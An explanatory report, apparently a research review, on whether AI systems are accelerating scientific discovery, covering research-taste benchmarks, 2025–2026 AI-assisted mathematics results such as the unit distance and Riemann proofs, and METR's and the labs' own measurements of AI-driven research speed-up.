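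Experimental results would be a better reward, and Si and colleagues tried this in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (January 2026). They built a system that automatically programs a model's ideas and runs the experiments, for two problems in training language models. Models searched by building on the best ideas so far. Within ten rounds, they raised the trained model's accuracy from 48% to 69% on one problem, and cut the time needed to train a small model to a set standard from 35.9 minutes to 19.7 on the other.

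Reinforcement learning on the same results was less successful. The average idea got better, but the best ideas didn't, because the model settled on simple changes that reliably worked. RLVR often causes this kind of loss of variety, and here it affected research ideas. This supports the execution hypothesis, but the training objective may be the cause. Yuksekgonul and colleagues avoided the problem by rewarding exceptional attempts rather than a high average. Their method might work better here, although experiments on language models take more compute than scoring a mathematical construction.

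Models can also learn to predict results before anyone runs an experiment. For *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues collected pairs of ideas with the same goal from published papers and recorded which idea had worked better. They trained GPT-4.1 on about 6,000 pairs and tested it on 1,585 pairs from papers published after its knowledge cutoff. Using a program that looked up related papers, it picked the better idea 77% of the time, while models without this training did no better than chance. On a set of language-processing ideas, it was right 64% of the time, compared with 49% for human experts.

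So practice improved one part of research taste beyond the level of these experts. The model was less accurate on unpublished ideas, including some from AI, choosing correctly 64% of the time. That is still useful to a laboratory that can test only some of its ideas. But both ideas in a pair had the same goal, so the model judged methods rather than questions. The same is largely true of Si and colleagues' experiments, in which people had already chosen the topics or problems. The citation judge that Tong and colleagues trained comes closer to judging questions, but it predicts what other researchers will cite.

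### Rediscovering relativity

It could take decades to see whether a model's concepts open a field, so two proposed tests use a past discovery instead. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed training a model only on texts from before 1911 and seeing whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Patel suggests a more extreme version, measuring how quickly a model that has read nothing written after 1700 could work out the theory.

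The earlier the cutoff, the harder it is to interpret a failure. By 1911, physicists had special relativity, the mathematics of curved spaces and accurate measurements of an anomaly in Mercury's orbit, none of which were available in 1700. A model that failed a test with a 1700 cutoff might have been unable to invent a new concept, or it might have lacked the observations that made one necessary.

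Several groups have built models with early cutoffs, mostly for other purposes. Historians and economists behind the Ranke-4B project, announced in December 2025, trained models with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946 to study how people of the time wrote and thought. In 2026, Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford released talkie, which has 13 billion weights and learned from about 260 billion tokens of text from before 1931. They tested it on Python, a programming language from the 1990s, by showing it a few example programs. It could write only very simple programs, mostly by making small changes to the examples. When shown a program that encodes a message by shifting each letter, it produced the decoder by changing an addition to a subtraction. This required some understanding of inverse operations, but it is far from inventing a field.

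Michael Hla tried the physics test directly in 2026 with a much smaller model trained on texts from before 1900. He described experiments whose results classical physics couldn't explain and asked the model what followed from them. Most answers were wrong or confused, but a few came close to the later theory, such as that light comes in definite quantities of energy. These few are weak evidence, because a judge who knows the right answer can pick a lucky sentence out of many attempts, even if the model had no basis for preferring it.

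Leaked knowledge is the main threat to these tests. Libraries sometimes record the wrong date for a book, and a reprint of an old work may have a modern introduction or footnotes. Despite its builders' efforts to filter out such texts, talkie could still state some facts about the Second World War. Knowledge can also leak in during later training. If a modern model grades the old one's answers, it may reward modern ways of thinking.

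The questions can reveal much of the answer. In 1900, physicists had many puzzles to choose from, and part of the achievement was seeing which ones needed a new theory. An experimenter who asks about the photoelectric effect has already made that choice for the model, much as Gick and Holyoak told people that one of the stories might help. A fairer test would give the model all the physics of the period and let it find the important problem.

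A failure would not be conclusive either, because historical texts are scarce. NVIDIA's model was trained on about 77 times as much text as talkie, and even talkie's builders had far more text than anyone could collect from before 1700. Testing the variety hypothesis would also require hundreds of practice environments free of later knowledge. Developers could use puzzles, games and old mathematics, but not programming or most office tasks.

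### What no benchmark yet measures

The organisers of First Proof consider discovering interesting conjectures and the right concepts at least as important as proving things. But they restricted their benchmark to proofs because, as Abouzaid and colleagues explain, they had no concrete proposal for measuring the rest. Models can already generate large numbers of conjectures. In *How AI is reshaping discovery in maths and physics* (June 2026), Burtsev, He and colleagues wrote that most of these are trivial, false or already known, and that experts still have to pick out those worth pursuing. They also wrote that no AI system had yet invented a radically new concept. In July, Epoch AI likewise described the most impressive AI results in mathematics as applications of known techniques. It hopes its benchmark will reveal when a model develops new theory to solve a problem, but mathematicians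 would have to study the solution to recognise this, and a new theory that solved none of the 50 problems would earn no credit.

The ability to find research questions should be easier to measure than the ability to open new fields. Researchers could mix models' questions with experts' questions, hide their sources, and record which questions specialists choose to work on for months and what they find. That would test the variety hypothesis directly. Si and colleagues came closest to this design, but they assigned the ideas to people instead of letting them choose.

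None of these benchmarks compares a leading model with its own base model, so they can't separate the effect of practice from those of reading and search. Only the companies that develop the models have the earlier versions.

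## The record of discoveries made with AI in 2025 and 2026

In April 2025, Patel remarked that language models had memorised nearly every known fact but, as far as he knew, had not made any discoveries. *How much has discovery accelerated?*, METR's August 2026 comparison of discovery rates before and after AI, quoted the remark, which was out of date by then. Three months later, a mathematician and a model proved the Riemann hypothesis. These discoveries can't isolate the effect of practice any better than the benchmarks can, but they include far harder problems than most benchmarks do, and in several cases one can tell which ideas were already known and which ones people supplied.

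### Erdős problems

Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve in May 2025. The system uses a language model to rewrite programs repeatedly and an automatic score to choose which versions to keep. DeepMind tried it on more than 50 mathematical problems and beat the best known result on about a fifth of them, mostly with slightly better constructions.

Paul Erdős left more than a thousand problems of widely varying difficulty, and they became a popular test for AI. The first big announcement came in October 2025, when an OpenAI executive mistakenly wrote that GPT-5 had solved ten of them. Thomas Bloom replied that the model had only found published solutions that his website had missed. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle, a proof-writing system from the company Harmonic, solved problem 728 with little human help. Nobody had published a solution, but people soon found similar results with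 similar proofs. Later, Liam Price and GPT-5.4 Pro settled problem 1202, which is also on mathematician Ben Green's well-known list of 100 problems.

### The unit distance problem

In April 2026, Bloom included the unit distance problem, which Erdős posed in 1946, in a list of the ten most important Erdős problems. Erdős arranged the points in a square grid, scaled so that a well-chosen distance equals one unit. If that distance is $\sqrt{5}$ times the grid spacing, a point inside the grid has 8 neighbours exactly one unit away, because $5 = 1^2 + 2^2$ and the steps of 1 and 2 can go along either axis and in either direction. If it is $\sqrt{65}$ times the spacing, the point has 16, because $65 = 1^2 + 8^2 = 4^2 + 7^2$. Larger numbers can give more neighbours but need a larger grid, so the number of neighbours grows more slowly than any fixed power of the number of points, $n$. Erdős conjectured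 that no arrangement does fundamentally better, meaning that the number of pairs one unit apart stays below $n^{1+\delta}$ for every positive $\delta$, once $n$ is large enough.

In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal models had disproved this conjecture. Each point of Erdős's grid corresponds to a number $a + bi$, where $a$ and $b$ are whole numbers and $i^2 = -1$. The disproof replaces these numbers with richer number systems, which contain many more elements of size one, and uses them to place points in the plane. It relies on a theory of infinite towers of number systems, which goes back to Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich in the 1960s, to show that suitable systems exist.

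Will Sawin of Princeton then showed that $\delta$ can be 0.014. Constant factors aside, $n^{0.014}$ is only about 1.2 for a million points and 25 for $10^{100}$ points, so nobody would have noticed the effect by drawing examples. An essay from the Mathematical Association of America credits the model with assuming that Erdős was wrong and then applying known approaches until one worked.

This is what the recombination hypothesis predicts. The execution hypothesis holds only if the solution was routine. That is hard to believe, because Jacob Tsimerman, who later won a Fields Medal, had tried and failed to disprove the conjecture, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*.

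### Counterexamples in July and August

The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, is about maps built from polynomials. One such map sends $(x, y)$ to $(x + y^2, y)$, and subtracting the square of the second number from the first undoes it. The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches space near each point, and for this map it is 1 everywhere. The conjecture was that whenever the determinant is a constant other than zero, polynomials can undo the map.

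On 19 July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, and Claude Fable 5 found a counterexample to a decades-old mathematical conjecture. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that another mathematician, Akhil Mathew, had suggested the problem and that several others verified the answer. The counterexample works in three or more dimensions, so it doesn't settle the two-dimensional case. Checking it is far easier than finding it, because a computer only has to calculate the determinant and confirm that two different points land in the same place.

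In early August, OpenAI published ten results from an internal version of its next model, Astra. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes each as solving, or making substantial progress on, a long-standing open problem. In one result, Astra constructed a group that is not sofic. A group is sofic if shuffles of finite sets can approximate it as closely as desired, and mathematicians had wondered for about 25 years whether every group is sofic.

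In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's estimate that the tokens needed to find the solutions would cost roughly $2,000 in total. Willison (2026) read the figure as the cost of each problem and pointed out that OpenAI had not reported how many problems it had spent money on without solving.

That same month, Anthropic had a team of Claude agents translate the known proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean. The work took eleven days and involved no new mathematics. People wrote only the one-line statement of the theorem and occasionally commented on priorities. This result is consistent with the execution hypothesis.

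### Navier–Stokes and the choice of a route

One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems is to determine whether a smooth flow that obeys the Navier–Stokes equations in three dimensions always stays smooth or can blow up, meaning its speed becomes infinite within a finite time. Under the official statement of the problem, a blowup also counts as a solution if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution of this kind. The announcement prompted the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026) to ask in *After Math* whether mathematics is about to be "solved" as many people consider chess and Go to be.

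At almost the same time, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, released a similar result for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. According to Willison, they had worked on the problem with Claude and OpenAI's Codex for almost a year before a breakthrough on 15 August. Their proof extends Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa's approach. As Tao (2026) explains it, the approach starts with a flow and repeatedly adds small, rapidly varying corrections. The slowly varying part of the flow amplifies each correction exponentially until it dominates the flow, and then the next correction can begin. Alpöge and Buckmaster made this work with a smooth outside force, where Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had needed a rougher one.

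Buckmaster objected that almost nobody else had been trying to use an outside force, and he doubted that a model given only the problem statement would arrive at this route within a few days. How OpenAI's model came to it is disputed. The dispute affects what the result shows, because if people chose the route, the model solved a much more precisely posed problem than the one the Millennium Prize describes.

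OpenAI also published a Lean proof. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that this proof does not correspond to the written one. The Lean proof still establishes the theorem, but it doesn't confirm the written argument.

In November, Alpöge and Buckmaster proved blowup without any outside force, again with a great deal of help from AI. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, describes this as a stronger result than OpenAI's. They first calculated an approximation to a flow that repeats its own pattern at ever smaller scales, then proved that an exact solution exists close to it. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, calls this one of the expected paths. Experts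 already knew roughly how a proof might go, but had not been able to carry it out. AI can therefore help solve a famous problem by carrying out a known plan that was too laborious for people alone.

### Four thousand problems in October

On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, which it introduced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. This time it also disclosed how many problems the model had received. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* puts the number at about 4,000 and reports that the results fell into 372 groups, or about one group for every eleven problems.

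Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent. They took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing time, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. A 9% success rate in so little time is remarkable for open problems, and more attempts at each problem would presumably raise it.

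The rate is only a rough guide to the model's ability. Some of the results are partial progress, and OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported. The rate also depends on which problems OpenAI put on the list. GPT-6 Astra solved only 3% of the Erdős problems that Bloom chose for their importance, but it was a different model and worked under different limits.

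### The Riemann hypothesis

In 1859, Bernhard Riemann conjectured where the zeta function equals zero. The positions of these zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. In August 2026, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician asked a research version of Claude to "take a real stab" at proving the Riemann hypothesis. The attempt failed, but according to Anthropic, Claude raised a lower bound in a closely related question about the zeros from 41.6% to 67.2% as a by-product. Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem* quotes Anthropic as not expecting these techniques to lead to a proof, and Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* judged the hypothesis no closer to a solution.

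On 20 November, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with Claude. It is 17 million lines of Lean and also covers the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which extends the claim to a family of similar functions. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two tools had confirmed that it proves the right statement, and several independent checkers had accepted every step.

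The starting point was a well-known analogue of Riemann's question in which polynomials over a finite number system replace whole numbers. André Weil proved that version in the 1940s, and Sergei Stepanov later found a simpler argument. To limit how many solutions an equation has, Stepanov constructed a polynomial of degree $d$ that vanishes $m$ times at every solution. Such a polynomial has at most $d/m$ different roots, so the equation has at most $d/m$ solutions. Vanishing $m$ times means that the polynomial and its first $m-1$ derivatives are all zero at that point, but whole numbers have no obvious derivative.

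Alpöge wrote that he combined two ideas in a simplified setting and then guided Claude to the corresponding situation in the full problem. There, a long chain of theta lifts takes the place of vanishing many times. Theta lifts are known operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Claude proposed a chain of about $\sqrt{X}$ lifts for a calculation with the numbers up to $X$, a length Alpöge expected to astonish other mathematicians. He also wrote that Claude far outpaced him towards the end, partly in areas he doesn't know well.

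Tao's first impression was that the proof uses the full power of modern arithmetic geometry and of the Langlands program, a set of connections between number theory and symmetry. So many of the ingredients were known, and a person supplied the initial direction. The use of theta lifts in place of repeated vanishing may be a new idea that applies beyond this problem, but mathematicians have yet to extract it from the code. It is also unclear why the November attempt succeeded after the August one failed, since an expert was now guiding the work and the model may also have improved.

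Four days later, OpenAI released solutions to two central problems in optimisation, which Sophie Huiberts described in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026). One is an efficient algorithm for linear programming, which means finding the best plan under constraints such as a limited budget. The number of arithmetic steps the algorithm takes does not depend on how many digits the numbers have. The other solution disproves the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, that a short path of edges connects any two corners of a high-dimensional polyhedron.

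### Posed problems, and what others have built on them

All the best-known results answer questions that people had stated, often decades earlier.

| Result | Question stated | Kind of answer |
|---|---|---|
| Unit distance, May | 1946 | Counterexample |
| Jacobian conjecture, July | 1939 | Counterexample |
| Non-sofic group, August | Around 2000 | Counterexample |
| Navier–Stokes, September and November | 2000, in the prize version | Counterexample |
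| Riemann hypothesis, November | 1859 | Proof |
| Linear programming, November | By 1998 | Algorithm |
| Polynomial Hirsch conjecture, November | Decades ago | Counterexample |

Most of the results on the list are counterexamples. These suit a system that can try a great many constructions, though most of the counterexamples listed still needed long proofs. The Riemann hypothesis differs because no single object could confirm it.

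The record has less to show of AI finding questions. The August result on the zeta function comes closest, because Claude switched from a problem it couldn't solve to one it could make progress on. But people had already been improving that bound, so Claude chose an existing question rather than inventing one. Solving the larger problems must also have involved many smaller questions, and Claude's proposal for the chain of theta lifts answered one of them.

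Mathematicians have already built on several AI results. Sawin improved the unit distance bound, and OpenAI mentions further developments in mathematics and theoretical computer science that the disproof inspired. OpenAI's results also include an argument that rules out Siegel zeros, which are hypothetical exceptions to the generalised Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge recognised the argument as a form of Stepanov's without the repeated vanishing, and this helped him reach his own proof within weeks. In *An experimental AI-math challenge*, Tao (2026) invited people to explore the recent arguments about these zeros by applying them to an older, already solved problem.

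In each of these cases, people adopted a method or a result. There is no documented case so far of researchers adopting a concept, a theory or a new kind of question that an AI system proposed on its own initiative. The Riemann proof could still become the first such case if its substitute for repeated vanishing proves useful elsewhere, though Alpöge would share the credit.

### How mathematicians judge the results

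Mathematicians disagree about how original this work is. A colleague of Tsimerman's, quoted in eWeek, credited the unit distance model with "original ingenious ideas", whereas the MAA essay emphasises known strategies and persistence. Both can be right, since nobody had applied this number theory to this problem before. Sanderson's image of a lightning bolt between two fields fits the result well, and he regards building a new theory as a different achievement.

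Daniel Litt has been reluctant to treat AI results as important merely because AI produced them. But he called the unit distance disproof the first autonomous AI result "that I find exciting in itself", according to Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem* (2026). Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, called it a milestone in AI mathematics.

In *Math 2.0*, an October lecture, Tao (2026) said that most problems at the frontier remain unsolved even after massive spending on computation. OpenAI's figures from the same month support him, since about nine in ten problems on its list yielded no published result. The Riemann proof came after the lecture, but one proof doesn't change that proportion much. Others expect AI to solve nearly all existing questions. METR quotes the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki, who predicted in August that AI would have solved about 99% of them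 by the end of 2026.

Tao's main concern is that solving problems was only ever a proxy for understanding. When proofs were scarce, anyone who solved a hard problem had usually learned something that others could use. Now that proofs are abundant, he argues, pursuing solutions alone harms mathematics. Tao (2026) had given Navier–Stokes as an example a few days before OpenAI's announcement. The answer would hardly change how engineers or weather forecasters model fluids, so much of the problem's value lay in the ideas people would develop while working on it. An AI solution could spoil the problem as a source of such ideas. On this view, new fields can open slowly even while many problems are being solved, and the solutions could be part of the reason.

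Others are already planning around the change. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, write that a model can produce a decent and sometimes excellent result within an hour, and want mathematicians to concentrate on understanding, judgement and vision. Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, urges mathematicians to decide what should happen to their subject instead of waiting to see. The argument is about who should choose the questions, so it would still apply if AI learned to choose them well. Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, recounts that Tsimerman gave up mathematical research immediately after receiving his Fields Medal, partly because he saw little future for the kind he enjoyed.

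### Has discovery sped up?

Famous results are weak evidence of the overall pace of discovery, so METR collected long series of discoveries, regardless of who made them, and looked for a change in pace around January 2026.

Reports of software vulnerabilities rose sharply. The maintainers of OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, disclosed 6 in 2025 and 39 in 2026 by 5 August. METR could confirm that AI found 18 of those 39. Reports for the Firefox browser rose from 210 in 2025 to 342 in 2026 by early August. The number of vulnerabilities that attackers were known to have exploited grew much more slowly, and the increase was generally smaller for severe flaws. Companies also spent heavily on the search, so the rise reflects their effort as well as the ability of AI systems.

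METR found that progress in mathematics had probably accelerated, but that the acceleration was hard to measure. Monthly papers on combinatorics in one large online archive nearly doubled between January and July 2026, from 377 to 743, but the number of papers is a poor measure of their value. Solutions to Erdős problems also increased, though METR had only crude dates for them and couldn't explain an earlier increase in 2024. Across several well-known lists of open problems, METR counted only three that AI had helped to solve in 2026, which it called weak evidence.

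That count was soon out of date. One of the lists contains 18 problems that the mathematician Stephen Smale proposed in 1998. By METR's count, people had solved four of them without AI, and the Jacobian counterexample settled a fifth. AI also helped to settle three others on the list, Navier–Stokes, linear programming and the Riemann hypothesis. It therefore helped to settle four of Smale's problems between 19 July and 24 November 2026, as many as people had settled in the previous 28 years.

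In optimisation, by contrast, METR examined seven long-running efforts to improve algorithms and found no clear acceleration in any of them. The closest to AI research is the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible on fixed hardware. Contestants and earlier researchers together cut the training time about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, but the five contributions credited to AI account for a fairly small share of that gain. Progress did become steadier after September 2025, possibly because people used AI without saying so. The AI researcher Jerry Tworek joked that it was reassuring, at least for the moment, that so much computing had achieved so little in the contest.

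| Effort | Long-run progress | AI's part by August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Small image classifier (CIFAR-10), training time | Record of 2.59 seconds before AI | One accepted record, about 23% faster |
| Stockfish chess program | About 50 rating points a year since 2013 | One 0.6% gain in speed |
| Exponent for multiplying large matrices | Down by 0.0024 since 2010 | None |

METR calls this something of a puzzle. Each of these efforts has a numerical score, which should suit reinforcement learning, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues had set several optimisation records by training a model on the problem itself. METR's possible explanations include lower spending, tasks that are harder for models, and laboratories keeping their improvements secret. Anthropic also restricts how much its public models help with some work on frontier AI.

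AI may also be contributing even if the rate of progress is steady. People have worked on some of these programs for years, and each further gain tends to be harder than the last, so the rate might have fallen without AI. METR's data can't show whether it would have. The data also end in August, before many of the year's largest results in mathematics.

### Which discoveries become visible

OpenAI's October release is an exception to the habit of announcing only successes. Companies may also keep some successes secret, since they have good reason not to reveal a cheaper way to train their models.

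Short prompts can make the human contribution look smaller than it was. METR notes that a generic request may hide the expertise that went into choosing the problem, training the model and checking the answer. For instance, Mathew made a good choice in suggesting the Jacobian conjecture, though the suggestion took only one message.

The record also leans heavily towards subjects in which computers can check the answers. Tao says AI laboratories concentrated on mathematics because proofs are objectively verifiable, nobody has to run a physical experiment, and the literature is large and mostly digital. Many other subjects lack at least one of these advantages. A chemist may need weeks in a laboratory to test one idea, and a historian may never get a definitive answer. Fast progress on proofs is therefore poor evidence of equally fast progress elsewhere.

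A new field would be the hardest kind of discovery to recognise. The unit distance disproof and the Riemann proof are only about six months apart, while group theory took decades to gain acceptance. An unreadable proof could lengthen the delay, because people have to understand an idea before they can use it. But mathematicians now have AI to help them read, and a strong incentive to search the Riemann proof for ideas. If it contains the beginnings of a new theory, they may recognise it much sooner than Liouville and Jordan recognised Galois's.

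## Evidence from inside AI laboratories

AI laboratories have unpublished information, including how well their unreleased models perform, which experiments fail and which improvements they keep secret. Between September and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published some measurements of how AI contributes to their research, and Anthropic let METR examine much more.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

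From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR studied Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and use of AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people and held about 15 interviews with Anthropic's staff. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free tokens. The team did not try the unreleased models itself.

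METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most of the team, but not all, held this view.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the score rose before and after October 2025.

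| Analysis | Later pace, relative to the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Alternative analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including other developers' models | 1.4 times |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, so the second row better shows how much the result depends on METR's choices. Most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. Anthropic's progress may also have been unusually slow before late 2025, which would make the later pace look faster by comparison.

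The score may instead have jumped once, when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, and otherwise risen as before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks one could argue this from the public models alone, but not once the unreleased ones are included. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as the earlier one also fits well. So the pace probably did rise, but perhaps by less than METR's main estimate.

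METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though other factors probably mattered a great deal in late 2025. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much AI contributed.

Outsiders can't check most of this. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what might slow research down. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could show other laboratories how to go faster.

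Anthropic had been more cautious in its public report in August, which described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the company gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

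### How much faster the researchers would have to be

A laboratory's progress also depends on computing power, so doubling that progress takes more than doubling the researchers' speed. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much more, using a simple model in which a system's capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods. Because the two factors are multiplied, their growth rates add. If better methods used to supply half of all progress and compute keeps growing as before, the methods must improve three times as fast for total progress to double. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty.

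Finding better methods takes both labour $L$ and compute for experiments $C$. If the two matter equally, the rate of improvement is proportional to $\sqrt{L \times C}$. To multiply that rate by $m$ without extra compute, a laboratory needs $m^2$ times as much effective labour. For the two- to threefold increase considered here, that is four to nine times as much. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times, because faster progress also uses up the easy improvements sooner.

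Anthropic's employees gave a similar figure in informal polls in October, estimating that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. In a May survey, METR (2026) had found that people typically reported working three times as fast with AI tools, but thought their work had become only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable.

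Code output is easier to measure, but it is still hard to interpret. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that each engineer contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, but states that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. METR researcher Thomas Kwa calculated that, if the code is as good and as concise as before, the eightfold increase implies that coding agents alone make researchers more than twice as fast. Kwa (2026) notes that some of his colleagues disagree.

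If the tenfold figure is right, it is hard to explain by faster coding alone, because any part of a job that stays at its old speed limits how much the whole job can speed up. If researchers used to spend a fifth of their time choosing experiments and interpreting results, and that part got no faster, their work could speed up at most fivefold, even if everything else took no time. A tenfold gain would then mean either that AI had sped up the thinking as well or that each human decision now directed many more experiments. The second explanation doesn't require the model to have research taste. However, the tenfold figure depends heavily on the assumption that labour and compute matter equally, which can't be tested with public data.

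### Who chooses the questions

In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern". It defines this as a system that does clearly specified research work under human direction, including tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By this definition, the intern works on problems that people have already posed.

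By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every workday of human labour. Before June, they had worked fewer total hours than people. The median researcher was using more than $600 worth of computing a day, and the heaviest tenth of users more than $7,000. However, OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including some managers and people who build infrastructure.

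OpenAI also sorted the tokens its agents wrote by type of research work, from deciding what to study to communicating the findings. Every category grew between January and August. In January, most of the tokens were code for research and infrastructure. Since then, technical help and monitoring training runs have grown notably, while high-level planning has remained a minimal share of the tokens.

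Token counts probably understate the importance of planning, because deciding to abandon a project may take one sentence, while writing its code may take many thousands of tokens. But OpenAI also says directly that people set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up a system.

Even on assigned work, the agents often needed help. People intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but they cover only tasks whose outcome OpenAI could establish. They therefore leave out the work of finding a question, where the main uncertainty is whether the question was worth asking.

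In September, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Leading a project could mean deciding what it should find out or running it after a person has set the goal, and only the first would be question finding. The percentage also doesn't show how important the work was.

Two other findings make the more modest reading more likely. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent between October 2025 and April 2026. In a typical session, people made most decisions about what to do, while Claude made most decisions about how to do it. The study covered Claude's users in general, not Anthropic's researchers, and the models have improved since. More directly, METR found that by October AI could not yet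 make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, though researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that such contributions might come soon.

Neither OpenAI's account nor METR's main conclusions credit a model with a new training method or research direction. This is weak evidence that models have produced none, because laboratories have good reason to keep such advances secret, and Anthropic redacted METR's estimates of algorithmic progress.

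### The same task with two models

Surveys and internal records can't separate the effect of AI from everything else that changes at a laboratory. Experiments can, but those on AI and productivity have become harder to run. METR (2026) reported in February that its study of software developers was probably missing the most active users of AI, mainly because developers' expectations of AI had risen. Lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, had probably made this worse. Some developers also chose different kinds of tasks when they could use agents, which made the comparison harder to interpret.

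METR's newer design avoids some of these problems by giving everyone an AI model and the same task. The pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours of active working time to make a program for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) run faster. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved with Opus 4.6 in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times.

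Random assignment makes this better evidence of cause and effect than a poll, but METR had already set the goal of making the program run faster and chosen a numerical score to measure success. Participants still had to think of ways to speed it up, so the result partly reflects skill at finding smaller questions within a given one.

The 1.8 also has little to do with METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic doubled, although the numbers are close. The pilot compares two models on one task, while METR's assessment compares a whole company's progress in two periods. The pilot doesn't isolate the effect of practice either, because Fable 5 and Opus 4.6 may differ in size and in the text they were trained on, as well as in what they practised.

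### Why every hypothesis can explain a doubled pace

Suppose a laboratory tests 40 ideas a month and 5% of them improve its models. It can double its progress by testing 80 ideas a month, or by having better ideas so that 10% of them work.

| | Ideas tested per month | Share that work | Improvements per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 40 | 5% | 2 |
| Faster execution | 80 | 5% | 4 |
| Better ideas | 40 | 10% | 4 |

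The execution hypothesis predicts the second row, because people supply the ideas and AI carries them out. The third row could come from recombination, if models suggest known methods from other fields, or from question finding, if they point researchers to more promising problems. A benchmark score would rise equally fast in all these cases.

Most of what the laboratories have disclosed is about the number of experiments. One Anthropic researcher told METR that programming an idea used to take a day or two, so people skipped some experiments, and that with AI they now try far more ideas. In August, the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached its highest level since tracking began in January 2025, although the company also had much more compute. OpenAI did not report what share of these experiments led to an improvement.

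The share of tested ideas that work would be informative even without knowing who proposed each one. Researchers presumably try their most promising ideas first, so if AI merely let them test twice as many, that share should fall. If it held steady or rose, people or models must have become better at choosing ideas. A laboratory could then record whether a person or a model proposed each idea, and compare how often people's ideas and models' ideas reached a major training run.

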